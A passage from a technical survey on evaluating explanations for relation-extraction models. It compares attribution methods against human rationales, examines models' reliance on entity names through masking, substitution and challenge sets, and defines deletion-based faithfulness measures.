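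Some labels mean that something is absent from the text, so people have no words to mark. Rationales covered about 35% of a comment that contained a personal attack, but under 5% of one that did not. TACRED has the same problem with *no_relation*, the label of most of its examples, so comparing words with a reference cannot evaluate explanations for those examples.

Carton and colleagues conclude that human rationales "may not be simply treated as gold standard". Part of their evidence comes from running models on text fragments. Fragments can produce odd predictions whether or not they are good rationales, so the researchers also trained models on only the words that people had marked. On three datasets, these models were more accurate than models trained and tested on full texts. The marked words can therefore be excellent evidence for the label even when a model trained on full texts does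 not rely on them.

Even words chosen by experts may not be the ones a model uses. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, worked with 99,125 passages that cancer-data specialists had highlighted in pathology reports to justify the primary site of a tumour. The passages average 14 words and cover about 4% of each report. Metzner and colleagues consider the passages plausible because experts chose them, but warn that they may not be faithful to a model. Models trained on the passages alone did worse than models trained on full reports, so the remaining text must also contain useful information. A model trained on full reports probably uses some of that information, and a faithful explanation would then include words outside the highlighted passages.

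### Rules and annotators for TACRED

Tang and Surdeanu made the most detailed comparison of this kind on TACRED. They tested a range of explanation methods alongside their own trained explainer, the component of their self-explaining model that marks words. They considered its explanations faithful by design, so they measured only agreement with reference words chosen by rules and by people.

Some of the rules are surface patterns. One extracts *per:city_of_birth* when "was born in" appears between a person and a city, and its reference is all three words. One author wrote another 38 rules from the training data. These match a key word, such as "work" or "write", that has the right grammatical links to both entities, and their reference is usually the key word alone. A rule supplied a reference only if its relation matched the dataset's label, and the rules covered about 24% of the test examples.

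The method that returned "born", "was" and a full stop had a token F1 of 0.4 against "born in". Its F1 would be 0.67 against the surface pattern, because "was" would count as correct, even though the explanation and the model are the same.

To create the human references, Tang and Surdeanu sampled 100 test sentences for which their model had predicted a relation, rightly or wrongly, and no rule had matched. Two annotators, both of them authors, marked the smallest set of words that would change the relation if replaced. In "SUBJ-PER was born in OBJ-CITY", for example, replacing "born in" with "moved to" changes the relation. The annotators worked independently and did not see any method's output. They did the same for 60 sentences from CoNLL04, an older dataset with relations such as *Work_For*.

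The annotators agreed on which tokens belonged to the explanation with a kappa of 69.8%. Tang and Surdeanu call this moderate, though DeYoung and colleagues call similar values substantial. Some disagreements were mistakes, while others arose because a sentence had more than one valid rationale, as in the sentence with both "CEO" and "president". To allow for this, Tang and Surdeanu scored each method against both annotators and used the higher score.

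The table gives token F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | TACRED, rules | TACRED, people | CoNLL04, rules | CoNLL04, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 30.3 | 26.5 | 69.4 | 38.9 |
| Gradient saliency | 30.2 | 23.4 | 42.4 | 24.4 |
| LIME | 32.5 | 18.1 | 68.5 | 30.1 |
| SHAP | 31.3 | 16.8 | 34.9 | 23.3 |
| CXPlain | 53.6 | 36.5 | 50.0 | 27.8 |
| Greedy addition | 40.8 | 30.2 | 29.6 | 32.2 |
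| Rationale model without rules | 8.5 | 8.3 | 9.8 | 9.3 |
| Every word between the entities | 78.2 | not reported | 77.3 | not reported |
| Trained explainer | 95.8 | 62.1 | 99.5 | 59.0 |

On TACRED, LIME and SHAP agreed poorly with the words people chose, but better than chance. Three words drawn at random from a sentence with 34 context words would score about 7 on average against a two-word reference. The ranking of the attribution methods also changed between datasets. CXPlain scored 10 points higher than attention against the words people chose on TACRED, but 11 points lower on CoNLL04. These results therefore do not identify a best attribution method for relation extraction, or for text classification in general.

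### How much the trained explainer's lead means

Marking every word between the two entities scored 78.2 on the rule-based test, beating all the methods for explaining a model even though it doesn't use one. Tang and Surdeanu point out that most references in this test came from surface patterns, which favour short stretches of text with few irrelevant words. That explains the score, but it also means that a procedure can score highly without any knowledge of the model. Unfortunately, the comparison with human annotators leaves out this baseline, which would have shown whether people's choices are as easy to guess.

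The explainer also learned from the same rules that supplied the references, and Tang and Surdeanu acknowledge that its score is not very surprising. When they allowed at most one rule per relation in training, it scored 75.0 against the rules, less than marking everything between the entities. It scored 91.3 with up to five rules per relation and 95.8 with all of them (7.3 per relation on average). The model's F1 on the relations stayed between 69 and 71, so adding rules mainly made the explainer better at imitating them.

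The explainer also imitated the style of the rules. Tang and Surdeanu think only "is" belongs in the explanation for "Like al-Shabab, the ADF is primarily a Muslim radical group", but the explainer marked several more words. They attribute this to the TACRED rules, which tend to contain several words. On CoNLL04, where most rules have a single key word, the explainer sometimes marked one word when none was necessary.

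The human references are a better test, because no rule matched those sentences. The explainer's lead of 26 points over CXPlain is too large to be explained by a small sample. But the paper has only two authors, so the person who wrote the 38 syntactic rules was also one of the annotators. The annotators didn't see the methods' output, which protects against favouring a particular method, but their choices could still reflect the same idea of what counts as a reason that was built into the rules.

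More importantly, the methods explained different models. The attribution methods explained an ordinary SpanBERT, which classifies from the whole sentence, while the trained explainer belongs to a model that classifies from the words the explainer marks. The two models have nearly equal F1 on TACRED (70.1 and 70.5), but they may make their predictions for different reasons. Where the explainer's model was wrong, SpanBERT may have predicted a different relation, in which case the attribution methods and the annotators were explaining different labels.

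In one TACRED sentence, a news report gives some percentages and then quotes the deputy head of "the Industrial Policy Department of the National Development and Reform Commission". The relation holds between the department and the commission. The trained explainer marked "of the", whereas LIME marked "down", "percentage" and "first", from the other end of the sentence. LIME may have failed here, since 2,000 random deletions are not many for a sentence this long, or SpanBERT may really be sensitive to those words, but the score is equally low in either case.

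The comparison on TACRED also favours the trained explainer because the attribution methods always mark three words, while the number of words the explainer marks can vary. With three words, even a perfect ranking would score at most 50 against a one-word reference and 80 against a two-word one.

Using the higher of a method's scores against two annotators is fair to a method that picks one of two valid rationales, but a faithful explanation can still score lower than an incomplete one. Suppose one annotator marks "CEO" and the other "president". A method that returns only "CEO" scores 100. If the model uses both titles, a faithful explanation names both and scores 67 against either annotator.

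Some of the reported numbers are also hard to reconcile with the stated settings. On CoNLL04, the attribution methods were set to return one word each. A single word cannot have higher recall than precision, yet SHAP has a recall of 36.4 and a precision of 18.2. Perhaps sentences with an empty reference counted as full recall. Whatever the cause, differences of a few points in the table deserve little weight.

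The result for the rationale model without rules is the most informative about whether overlap measures faithfulness. Tang and Surdeanu built this model by replacing their explainer with one that learns only from the relation labels, and they left the rest of the full model unchanged. It also classifies from the entities and the words it marks, so if that design makes the full model's explanations faithful, it makes these faithful too. Its F1 on TACRED's relations was 69.1, close to the full model's. But it marked far too many words, with a recall of 70% and a precision under 5% against the words people chose, and its overlap score was 8.3, compared with 62.1 for the full model. By Tang and Surdeanu's argument, the two models are equally faithful, so the difference in overlap must reflect plausibility.

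### Supporting sentences in distant supervision

A reference can also consist of whole sentences. This suits distant supervision, where software labels training data by looking up facts in a knowledge base. The software groups all sentences that mention a pair of entities into a bag and labels the bag with the relations the knowledge base lists for that pair. Many of the sentences have nothing to do with the relation.

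In *Relation Extraction with Explanation*, Shahbazi, Fern and colleagues (2020) annotated the test set of FB-NYT, a dataset that combines *New York Times* articles with facts from the knowledge base Freebase. The test set has 1,950 bags with at least one relation, containing 6,444 sentences, and the team marked whether each sentence supports the relation. For example, a sentence about bail conditions supports the relation *capital* between Namibia and Windhoek because it mentions "windhoek, namibia's capital" in passing, but a sentence about a billboard opposite a park in Windhoek does not.

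The team then paired supporting sentences with irrelevant ones from the same bag, making 1,097 pairs, and checked whether an explanation method scored the supporting sentence higher. They report Kendall's tau, which here is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Random ordering would give a tau of about 0, and a tau of 0.69 means that about 85% of the pairs are in the right order.

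They tested two models. CNNs+ATT weights the sentences in a bag with attention, separately for each relation. DirectSup uses a classifier, trained on extra labelled data, to estimate how likely a sentence is to express any relation at all. The explanation methods were these weights, leave-one-out and two gradient methods, all applied to sentences instead of words. Each model came in three versions: one with the entities' names, one with detailed entity types instead of names, and one with both. The table gives Kendall's tau for cases where the model gave the correct relation a probability of at least 0.76.

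| Model and input | Leave-one-out | Saliency | Gradient times input | Model's own weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNs+ATT, names | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| CNNs+ATT, types | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| CNNs+ATT, names and types | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| DirectSup, names | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| DirectSup, types | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| DirectSup, names and types | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

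Replacing names with types raised the correlation for every method on both models. Models given both names and types were the most accurate of the three versions, but their correlations were lower than with types alone in all eight comparisons. Shahbazi and colleagues suggest that a model without names has to use the sentence's content.

If so, the scores changed because the models changed, while the explanation methods stayed the same. The methods may have scored low on models with names because those models relied little on the supporting sentences. A researcher who saw only those scores might have blamed the methods. An experiment that alters the model is therefore more informative than a single overlap score. The scores moved in the direction one would expect if the methods were identifying what the models relied on, but this doesn't prove that they were.

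The correlations were much weaker, between −0.20 and 0.21, when these models gave the correct relation a probability of 0.25 or less. This is hardly a fault in the explanations, since a model that misses a relation would not necessarily rank the supporting sentence first.

Shahbazi and colleagues also added irrelevant "distractor" sentences to the training bags and penalised the model when a distractor had a high gradient-times-input score. For DirectSup with types, this raised the correlation for gradient times input from 0.40 to 0.49. The training partly guaranteed that gain because it optimised the same quantity. The correlation for the model's own weights, which the training did not target, also rose from 0.28 to 0.45. In CNNs+ATT with types, the correlation for the model's own weights fell from 0.73 to 0.70.

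### Trigger words in dialogue

In *Dialogue-Based Relation Extraction*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2020) present DialogRE, a dataset of 1,788 dialogues from the sitcom *Friends*. Unusually, they annotated words as well as relations. For each relation, they marked a trigger, the smallest continuous stretch of text that most clearly indicates it. When one character asks another "Any sign of your brother?", for example, "brother" is the trigger for *per:siblings*.

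Only 49.6% of the relations have a trigger. The share is 100% for places of birth and 94.7% for *per:friends*, but 0.7% for alternate names and 0% for ages. Yu and colleagues suggest that speakers can leave a relation implicit when the two entities are of different types, because few relations are then possible. An evaluation based on triggers therefore provides little evidence about the relations that a model is most likely to infer from entity types.

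If several stretches of text could serve as the trigger, the annotators kept only one. A second annotator relabelled the relations, and agreement was high at a kappa of about 0.87, but Yu and colleagues give no agreement figure for the triggers.

*D-REX* (Albalak, Embar and colleagues, 2021) trains a system on DialogRE to extract an explanation for each likely relation and then use it to rerank the relations. The stronger version had a token F1 of 57.2 against the triggers. The team examined 100 of its explanations that differed from the trigger and judged that 61 still indicated the correct relation between the correct people.

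They also showed crowd workers pairs of differing explanations without saying which was the reference. The workers preferred the trigger in 43.7% of cases and the system's explanation in 12.1%. The other 44.3% were ties, including some cases where three workers gave three different answers. So in more than half of these cases, people did not clearly prefer the reference.

D-REX also provides some evidence in favour of overlap scores. Over 30 training runs, higher token F1 correlated strongly (0.87 in absolute value) with a larger loss of accuracy when Albalak and colleagues masked the explanations in the input of a separate relation model. But the runs came from only six kinds of system, which varied widely in quality, and some had been trained to find words whose removal lowers a model's performance. Masking even the best explanations left the relation model with 82% of its F1. The result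 suggests that systems that find triggers better also tend to find words that matter to a model, but it can't show whether any single explanation is faithful.

### What agreement with people can show

Agreement is most informative when a method scores high without having learned from the references. LIME would be unlikely to pick out "born in" repeatedly for a model that ignored those words. But a high score can have other causes, such as a preference for words between the entities, so it should first be compared with simple baselines like Tang and Surdeanu's. A low score is much harder to interpret because the explanation may be wrong, the model may have bad reasons, or the annotator may have marked only one of several good reasons.

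Lu and Ma (2024) argue in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* that the two goals are compatible. They compared six attribution methods on sentiment, intent and topic classification, using word rankings from GPT-4 in place of human annotation. On samples from the sentiment and intent data, GPT-4's rankings correlated with one human researcher's at 0.71 to 0.86. Shapley values and LIME did best on deletion tests, and on sentiment and intent they shared over 60% of their top four words with GPT-4. But those texts averaged seven to nine words, so four words chosen at random would match about half of GPT-4's top four.

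Another result from Lu and Ma supports their view better. On topic classification, deleting the words GPT-4 chose affected the classifiers more than deleting those chosen by any gradient or attention method. GPT-4 had seen the text and the predicted label but not the classifier's workings. Apparently, if a model has learned roughly what people would expect, one can guess fairly well which words matter to it without seeing its workings. The guess would fail for a model that had learned a shortcut, which is when an explanation is most needed.

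Plausibility can also be a goal in itself. Someone who checks extracted facts before they enter a database wants to see the words that support each fact, and may not care how the model found it. For that purpose, human rationales are the right standard. They also help in training. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) found that human judges rated a text classifier's explanations more highly when its attention had been trained on human rationales.

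For this use, researchers can skip references and test whether a reader can give the right label from the explanation alone. Hu and colleagues had people name the relation in TACRED examples from either the extracted rationale or the full sentence. People scored an F1 of 89.3 with the rationales and 87.6 with the full sentences. This test accepts any valid rationale, but it needs a length limit, because otherwise a method could do well by returning the whole sentence. Hu and colleagues let rationales keep up to 60% of the tokens, so readers often still saw most of the sentence.

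The defence is weaker when people use an explanation to decide whether to trust a prediction. Tang and Surdeanu show a CoNLL04 example in which their model's prediction differs from the label, and only their own explainer marks words that could "defend" the prediction. They add that one could argue the prediction is correct and the label should change. A convincing explanation can expose a wrong label, but if the label is right, it makes the model's mistake harder to notice.

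## Relation models that decide from the entity names

An explanation that marks "Irene Morgan Kirkaldy" and "Baltimore" but not "born" scores badly when compared with the words people marked. The score is low whether the explanation method failed or the model really did decide from the names. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher needs evidence about the model that doesn't come from the explanation. For example, they can give the model only the names, or keep the names and rewrite the rest of the sentence. Such experiments show that many relation models rely heavily on names, though some of the best-known evidence is weaker than it looks.

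### Word-level evidence in DocRED

*Did the Models Understand Documents?* (Chen, Chen and Zhou, 2023) compares the words that people and models rely on in DocRED, a dataset of short Wikipedia documents. A model has to find the relations between all the entities in each document, and at least 45% of the annotated facts require reading more than one sentence.

DocRED already listed the sentences that support each fact, but the team wanted the specific words, so their annotators marked 27,732 evidence words for 7,342 facts in 699 documents. To keep annotators from settling for the first good reason, the team had each one check whether the relation could still be inferred with the previously marked words masked. If it could, the annotator marked more words and passed the document on, until nobody found anything to add. These reference annotations should therefore cover every line of reasoning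 in the text, which most human rationales don't.

Chen and colleagues then applied integrated gradients, with an all-zero baseline, to two document-level models, ATLOP and DocuNet. The highest-scoring tokens were often entity names and punctuation, especially full stops. In one document, the model correctly predicted that the gymnast Věra Čáslavská was a Czech citizen. Integrated gradients highlighted her name, while human annotators had marked the phrase "their nation" later in the same sentence as the evidence. Tokens at certain positions in a document also scored higher on average, although the human-marked evidence was spread almost evenly across positions.

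To put a number on the mismatch, the team borrowed mean average precision (MAP) from research on recommender systems:

MAP(K) = (1/T) × Σ over t of [ (1/K) × Σ from i = 1 to K of P(t, i) × m(t, i) ]

T is the number of facts, and K is the number of top-scoring words considered. m(t, i) is 1 if the i-th highest-scoring word for fact t is in the human evidence and 0 otherwise. P(t, i) is the share of the first i words that are in the evidence. Suppose K = 4, people marked two words as evidence for a fact, and the top four are an evidence word, a name, the other evidence word and a comma. P is 1 at the first evidence word and 2/3 at the second, so the fact scores (1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42.

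Every model Chen and colleagues scored had a MAP below 10%, which they call far worse than a normal recommender system. But the formula divides by K even when a fact has fewer than K evidence words, so a perfect ranking in the example would score only 0.5. The dataset has about 3.8 evidence words per fact, so a perfect ranking would score about 8% at K = 50, one of the settings they mention. The result is more informative at K = 1, where MAP is the share of facts whose top-ranked word is in the human evidence.

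### What remains without integrated gradients

These findings all depend on integrated gradients being faithful to the models. Chen and colleagues chose it for its "verified simplicity and faithfulness", citing the paper by Sundararajan and colleagues that introduced it. But Sundararajan and colleagues argue from general principles, which can't establish that the scores are right for ATLOP. If the scores are wrong, the full stops and the low MAP may reflect a fault in integrated gradients.

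In one experiment, the team gave the models texts of the form "A X B", where A and B were the two entities and X was the words that integrated gradients scored highest. If the models relied on those words, adding them to the names should have improved the predictions. F1 fell instead, which gives some reason to doubt that they did. Perhaps the fragments were too strange for the models to process, in which case the result is not evidence for or against integrated gradients.

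The same experiment also produced the paper's most convincing result, which doesn't depend on any attribution method. Given only the two entity names, with no context words, the models reached an F1 of 53%, about 85% of their normal performance. Two names alone are as strange an input as any other fragment, and strange inputs usually make a model perform worse, so a high score on one is more convincing than a low score.

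Li, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Bias Analysis of BERT-based Relation Extraction*, trained BERT on full TACRED sentences, including the names. It had an F1 of 67.5 on normal test sentences, 42.9 when given only the names, and 36.6 when given the sentence with the names masked. They concluded that names contribute even more than the text. But this BERT had never seen masked entities during training. When they masked half of the entities in the training data, F1 on masked sentences rose to 55.8, while the names-only score stayed at 42.9. So most of the drop to 36.6 came from the unfamiliar masks. Still, a model that used the names only to locate the two entities would score far below 42.9 when given only the names.

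Chen and colleagues also tested six models with six kinds of attack on documents. The first three changed the human evidence words, and for these the table gives the share of predicted relations that stayed the same. The other three changed the entity names, and for these the table gives F1, which was between 61 and 67 on the original documents.

| Attack | Result across the six models |
|---|---|
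| Mask the evidence words | 79–89% of predictions unchanged |
| Replace an evidence word with an antonym | 90–95% unchanged |
| Replace an evidence word with a synonym | 93–99% unchanged |
| Mask all entity names | F1 of 6–35 |
| Shuffle the names within a document | F1 of 14–23 |
| Use names absent from the training data | F1 of 6–8 |

The most damaging result comes from masking the evidence words. Under the masking rule, people could no longer infer the relation from the remaining text, but the models still predicted it at least 79% of the time. Replacing evidence words with antonyms is a rougher test because an antonym doesn't always change the relation. Two people remain siblings if "older brother" becomes "younger brother". Still, a model that used the evidence words should keep its prediction much less often with antonyms than with synonyms, and these models kept theirs only 3 to 7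 percentage points less often. In one example, "starting at" became "ending at" in a sentence about the Second World War and 1 September 1939, and the model still predicted *start time*.

The attacks on names are harder to interpret. Masking every name also hides when two sentences are about the same person, which a careful reader would need to know. Shuffling can put a city where a person belongs, as in "Baltimore, who was born and reared in Irene Morgan Kirkaldy", so some of the fall in F1 is a reasonable response to sentences that don't make sense.

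Some evidence also favours integrated gradients. Ranking five models by MAP gave roughly the same order as ranking them by how often masking the evidence changed their predictions. This support is weak, because two of the five differed by only 0.02 percentage points on the masking test. In *Normal vs. Adversarial*, Li and colleagues found that 63% to 79% of the automatic word swaps that changed a prediction on TACRED involved at least one of the three context tokens with the highest scores. The attacks changed about five to seven tokens per sentence. In a sentence with 34 context words, that many random changes would include at least one of the top three roughly 40% to 50% of the time. Integrated gradients therefore does better than chance at finding words that matter. But the attacks didn't change the entities, so this check can't confirm that high scores on names are correct.

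Assuming that an explanation method is faithful can also make a test of the model invalid. In their 2020 paper, Li and colleagues masked the one or two tokens with the highest integrated-gradients scores in each TACRED sentence and relabelled the masked sentence as having no relation. BERT's F1, with *no_relation* counted as a label, fell from 87.7 to 32.6 with one masked token and 45.1 with two. They interpreted the drop as a failure of counterfactual reasoning. But if the method masks "in" in "Hanks lived in the New York City", readers can still tell where Hanks lived. BERT would be right to keep its prediction, and the test would count it as an error.

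### Replacing names with others of the same type

A names-only score doesn't show whether a model relies on the particular names or on the entity types they imply. A model can infer from "Baltimore" that the object is a city even if the word never appeared beside Kirkaldy's name in its training data. Replacing each entity with another of the same type lets the model use the type but not what it has learned about the original name.

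In *Rethinking Relation Extraction*, He, Chu and colleagues (2025) built a test from TACRED and its two relabelled versions by replacing the entity names with names from the knowledge base Wikidata. They trained a separate model to predict relations from names alone and preferred replacements that gave this model the least information about the relation. They then used GPT-2 to pick the most natural-sounding sentence. On TACRED, the F1 of LUKE, a language model pretrained to represent entities as well as words, fell from 70.8 to 44.4. On Re-TACRED, which has cleaner labels, it fell from 88.9 to 39.4, so wrong labels are unlikely to be the main cause of the drop.

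Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues (2025), in *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction*, found a much smaller fall. They also replaced entity names with others of the same type, taken from Wikipedia, and LUKE-Large's score on TACRED fell from 71.1 to 63.8. The choice of names probably explains much of the difference, since He and colleagues selected theirs to be unhelpful. A figure for how much a model relies on names therefore means little without knowing how the names were replaced.

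Both teams also tried to reduce the models' reliance on names. He and colleagues trained models to give similar predictions before and after a name was replaced. For the model by Zhou and Chen, this raised F1 on sentences with replaced names from 50.9 to 70.0, while F1 on the original test sentences only went from 71.3 to 72.0. The two versions therefore perform about equally well on the original sentences but use names very differently. An attribution method that gave the names equally high scores in both versions would be hard to trust.

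Mensah and colleagues add random noise to the entity embeddings and let the model learn how much to add. With this method, LUKE-Large scored 70.4 on the original sentences and 66.5 on sentences with replaced names, whereas training with masked names gave 63.6 and 61.7. They also treat the amount of noise as an explanation, taking little noise to mean that the model relied on the entity and a lot to mean that it relied on the context. This seems doubtful, because the model sets the noise from the entity's input embedding, before its main layers combine the name with the rest of the sentence. The noise may indicate how informative a name tends to be, but not how much the name mattered to a particular prediction.

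### Showing people and models the entities first

*Explaining Relation Classification Models with Semantic Extents* (Klöser, Büsgen and colleagues, 2023) tests people and a model with nearly the same procedure. It uses ACE 05, a dataset of news, online discussions and phone conversations, and includes only entity pairs with a relation, so *no_relation* is not an option. A person first sees only the two entities and can name the relation or ask for more words. Words are added in a fixed order, starting with those grammatically attached to each entity, then the verbs that connect the two, then everything between them, and eventually the whole sentence. The paper calls the words visible at the time of the decision the semantic extent.

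In "He had previously worked at NBC Entertainment", the entities are "He" and "NBC Entertainment". From these alone, he could be an employee or a visitor, and adding "at" leaves both possible. Once "worked" is added too, the relation must be employment, so the semantic extent is "He worked at NBC Entertainment".

Two annotators worked through 220 examples and usually needed some context beyond the entity names. The RoBERTa-base model received words in the same order as the annotators. Klöser and colleagues counted the model as having decided once it gave the same label as for the full sentence, with a probability above a threshold. It often decided from the entity names alone. Those predictions had an F1 of 0.86, against 0.77 for the rest, so ordinary test scores reward this behaviour.

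The comparison is not quite fair to the model, because people could say they were unsure but the model had to choose a label every time. ACE 05 also counts words such as "wife" as entity mentions. In "the wife of one of my friends", the first entity more or less states the relation, so a person would be right to rely on it. The same can happen with names. Smirnova and colleagues left out *org:website* when they collected human rationales for TACRED (described below), because usually only the entity names matter for it.

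The follow-up experiment is more persuasive. Klöser and colleagues used ChatGPT to rewrite the context around a pair of entities so that the relation changed. For example, "His wife and one of my friends are coworkers" contains the same two entities as the phrase above but a different relation. They took 12 pairs for which the model had predicted the relation from the entities alone and 12 for which it had needed context, and made 120 rewritten samples for each group. The prediction changed for 41% of the samples in the first group and 84% in the second.

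This result needs no attribution method, and the input is ordinary text. ChatGPT may sometimes have failed to change the relation, but that should affect both groups about equally. The main weakness is that each group has only 12 pairs, and results varied widely within the groups, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points in the first and 20 in the second. If these figures describe the spread across pairs, the 43-point gap between the groups is still about four standard errors. The new context did change the prediction in two fifths of the first group, so a model that *can* decide from the entities alone doesn't necessarily ignore everything else.

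Klöser and colleagues also tried input reduction, an existing method that works in the opposite direction. It starts with the full sentence and uses gradients to remove the least influential words as long as the prediction stays the same. If the entities are enough for a prediction, input reduction should be able to remove all the other words. It hardly ever did, and the remaining text tended to be longer than the semantic extent. This is probably because the search has to pass through many broken sentences and gets stuck when one of them changes the prediction. A researcher who used only input reduction would have missed the model's reliance on the entity names.

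### The right words with the wrong entities

Masking the names doesn't solve the whole problem. *Exposing Shallow Heuristics of Relation Extraction Models with Challenge Data* (Rosenman, Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) studies a different shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in a dataset but that a person would not accept as a reason for it. A model can check that the sentence mentions a birth, and that the two entities are a person and a date, without checking *who* was born. In the sentence "Ed was born in 1561, the son of John, a carpenter, and his wife Mary," the shortcut gives the right date of birth for Ed but also assigns 1561 to John and Mary.

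This hardly lowers a model's score on TACRED, because only 3.46% of the dataset's sentences have entity pairs with different labels. Rosenman and colleagues therefore built a challenge set, which is a set of test examples chosen to expose a particular weakness. They ran a SpanBERT model trained on TACRED over Wikipedia and looked for sentences where it assigned the same relation to at least two entity pairs. They sampled 100 sentences for each of 30 relations and judged every suitable pair by hand, which gave 10,844 examples.

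| Model | Accuracy where the relation holds | Accuracy where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT | 89.7 | 42.5 |
| KnowBERT | 84.2 | 62.9 |
| RoBERTa | 82.9 | 65.3 |
| BERT | 70.0 | 64.8 |
| SpanBERT trained to answer questions | 71.5 | 78.7 |

SpanBERT's suspicious predictions determined which sentences entered the challenge set, so the selection partly explains its low score in the second column. The other three relation models played no part in the selection but still wrongly accepted more than a third of the false pairs. The last model was trained to answer questions such as "When was Ed born?" and had no training on TACRED. It was much worse than SpanBERT on TACRED, with an F1 of 59.1 against 70.8, but better at rejecting false pairs. Adding half of the challenge set to SpanBERT's training data raised its accuracy on false pairs in the other half from 41.6 to 83.4 and barely changed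 its F1 on TACRED.

This shortcut is hard to detect from word-level explanations. Suppose a model predicts the date-of-birth relation between Ed and 1561, and an attribution method marks "born". The explanation matches the human reference perfectly, and may well be faithful, since the model did use "born". But one score per word can't show whether the model connected the birth to Ed or would have made the same prediction for John. To find the fault, a researcher has to change the entity pair and see whether the prediction changes.

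### Using the mismatch to find errors

If a mismatch with human reasons can indicate a bad model, such mismatches might also help find the model's mistakes. *XCrowd* (Smirnova, Yang and Cudre-Mauroux, 2024) tested this idea on CoNLL04 and on TACRED with the corrected labels of Alt and colleagues. Crowd workers chose the relation in a sentence and then marked the words that led them to it. The paper calls these words what the model *should know*, and the words that LIME or SHAP marks what the model *really knows*. The differences between the two sets are the model's "unknowns". For *per:cause_of_death*, SpanBERT's explanations included dates and places, which often appear in reports of a death but don't state its cause.

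The table gives the average token F1 against the crowd's words on TACRED, separately for correct and wrong predictions. PA-LSTM is an older network from the creators of TACRED.

| Model | LIME, correct | LIME, wrong | Words between entities, correct | Words between entities, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-LSTM | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| SpanBERT | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| RoBERTa | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

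These scores are much higher than the 18 out of 100 LIME scored for SpanBERT in Tang and Surdeanu's comparison with human annotators. One reason is that Smirnova and colleagues chose each sentence's cut-off between important and unimportant words to maximise agreement with the crowd. Even with these cut-offs, LIME scored slightly lower for SpanBERT and RoBERTa than marking every word between the entities.

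LIME's agreement with the crowd was 0.25 to 0.47 lower on wrong predictions, which Smirnova and colleagues read as a sign of wrong reasoning. Agreement also fell by 0.15 to 0.21 for a baseline that marks the words between the entities and uses no model. As Smirnova and colleagues note, models make more errors when the entities are far apart with irrelevant text between them. When a prediction is wrong, LIME is also explaining a different relation from the one the crowd marked words for, so some disagreement is inevitable. The additional fall in LIME's agreement, beyond the baseline's, may reflect something about the models.

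The error-prediction experiment is a better test because it doesn't assume that LIME is faithful. The team trained a decision tree to predict which of a model's predictions were wrong. For SpanBERT, the tree had an F1 of 0.42 using only the sentence and the prediction, and 0.47 when it also had the words LIME marked. Random guessing scored 0.31. The explanations therefore add a little useful information. A second approach flagged a prediction when its explanation resembled none of the human rationales for that relation. It caught 98% of SpanBERT's errors, but fewer than a quarter of the predictions it flagged were wrong.

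### Language models that recognise the entities

Most of these experiments used models with up to a few hundred million parameters, trained on one dataset. Large language models have read far more about famous people and companies, so they might rely on names even more. He and colleagues say they do, citing work from 2021 and 2023. Mensah and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy doesn't easily extend to such models.

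Results from 2026 are more encouraging, though they come from neighbouring tasks. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tested five language models on cases where a single text contradicted what they had learned in training. Four of them followed the text at least 94% of the time. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) had language models label attributes of named people. None answered from memory when the text contradicted what they had learned about a person. Some did when the text gave too little evidence, most often for musicians (26.5% of the time), but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never did.

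If relation extraction behaves the same way, rewriting a sentence to state a different relation would make these models appear not to rely on entity names. A sentence in which Kirkaldy only changes trains in Baltimore would be a better test, because a model that has memorized her biography might still predict *per:city_of_birth*. Comparing explanations with human rationales could not detect this error, because the correct label is *no_relation*.

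## Deleting words to test an explanation

Deletion tests remove the words that an explanation marks and check whether the model's output changes, as it should if the model relied on those words. The tests need no human annotations of which words the model should have used, because the score depends on the model's behaviour. They assume that a model's output for a sentence with missing words shows how it handled the complete sentence. Critics dispute this because sentences with missing words are unlike the training data.

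### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two standard measures come from the ERASER benchmark, where DeYoung and colleagues define them as

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Here x is the input, r is the rationale, and m is the probability of the class the model predicts for the full input. That class stays fixed, even if the model would predict a different one for the shortened text. Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability after removing the rationale, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall after removing everything except the rationale, so lower is better. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, because a score of 0.60 means the rationale is far from sufficient.

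The invented probabilities from earlier for "SUBJ-PER born in OBJ-CITY" (0.90 in full, 0.80 without "in", 0.30 without "born" and 0.10 with only the entities) give these scores:

| Rationale | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "born" | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 |
| "in" | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |
| "born in" | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 | 0.90 − 0.90 = 0 |

"Born" scores better than "in" on both measures. The first two rows mirror each other because the sufficiency of a rationale always equals the comprehensiveness of the words it leaves out. For a one-word rationale, comprehensiveness equals the leave-one-out score, so no method can beat leave-one-out on this measure when choosing a single word.

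Some later papers use the names differently. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) calls its test a sufficiency estimate, although the test removes the most important words. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models* (Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita, 2025) also describes sufficiency as removing the most salient tokens. Both descriptions fit DeYoung and colleagues' definition of comprehensiveness, so anyone comparing scores across papers should check which words the researchers deleted.

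Both measures range from −1 to 1. A negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident after the rationale was deleted, which counts against the explanation. A negative sufficiency means that the model was more confident with the rationale alone than with the full text. The model's initial confidence limits both scores. A probability of 0.45 can't fall by more than 0.45, however good the explanation is, so a difference in scores between two models may reflect only a difference in confidence.

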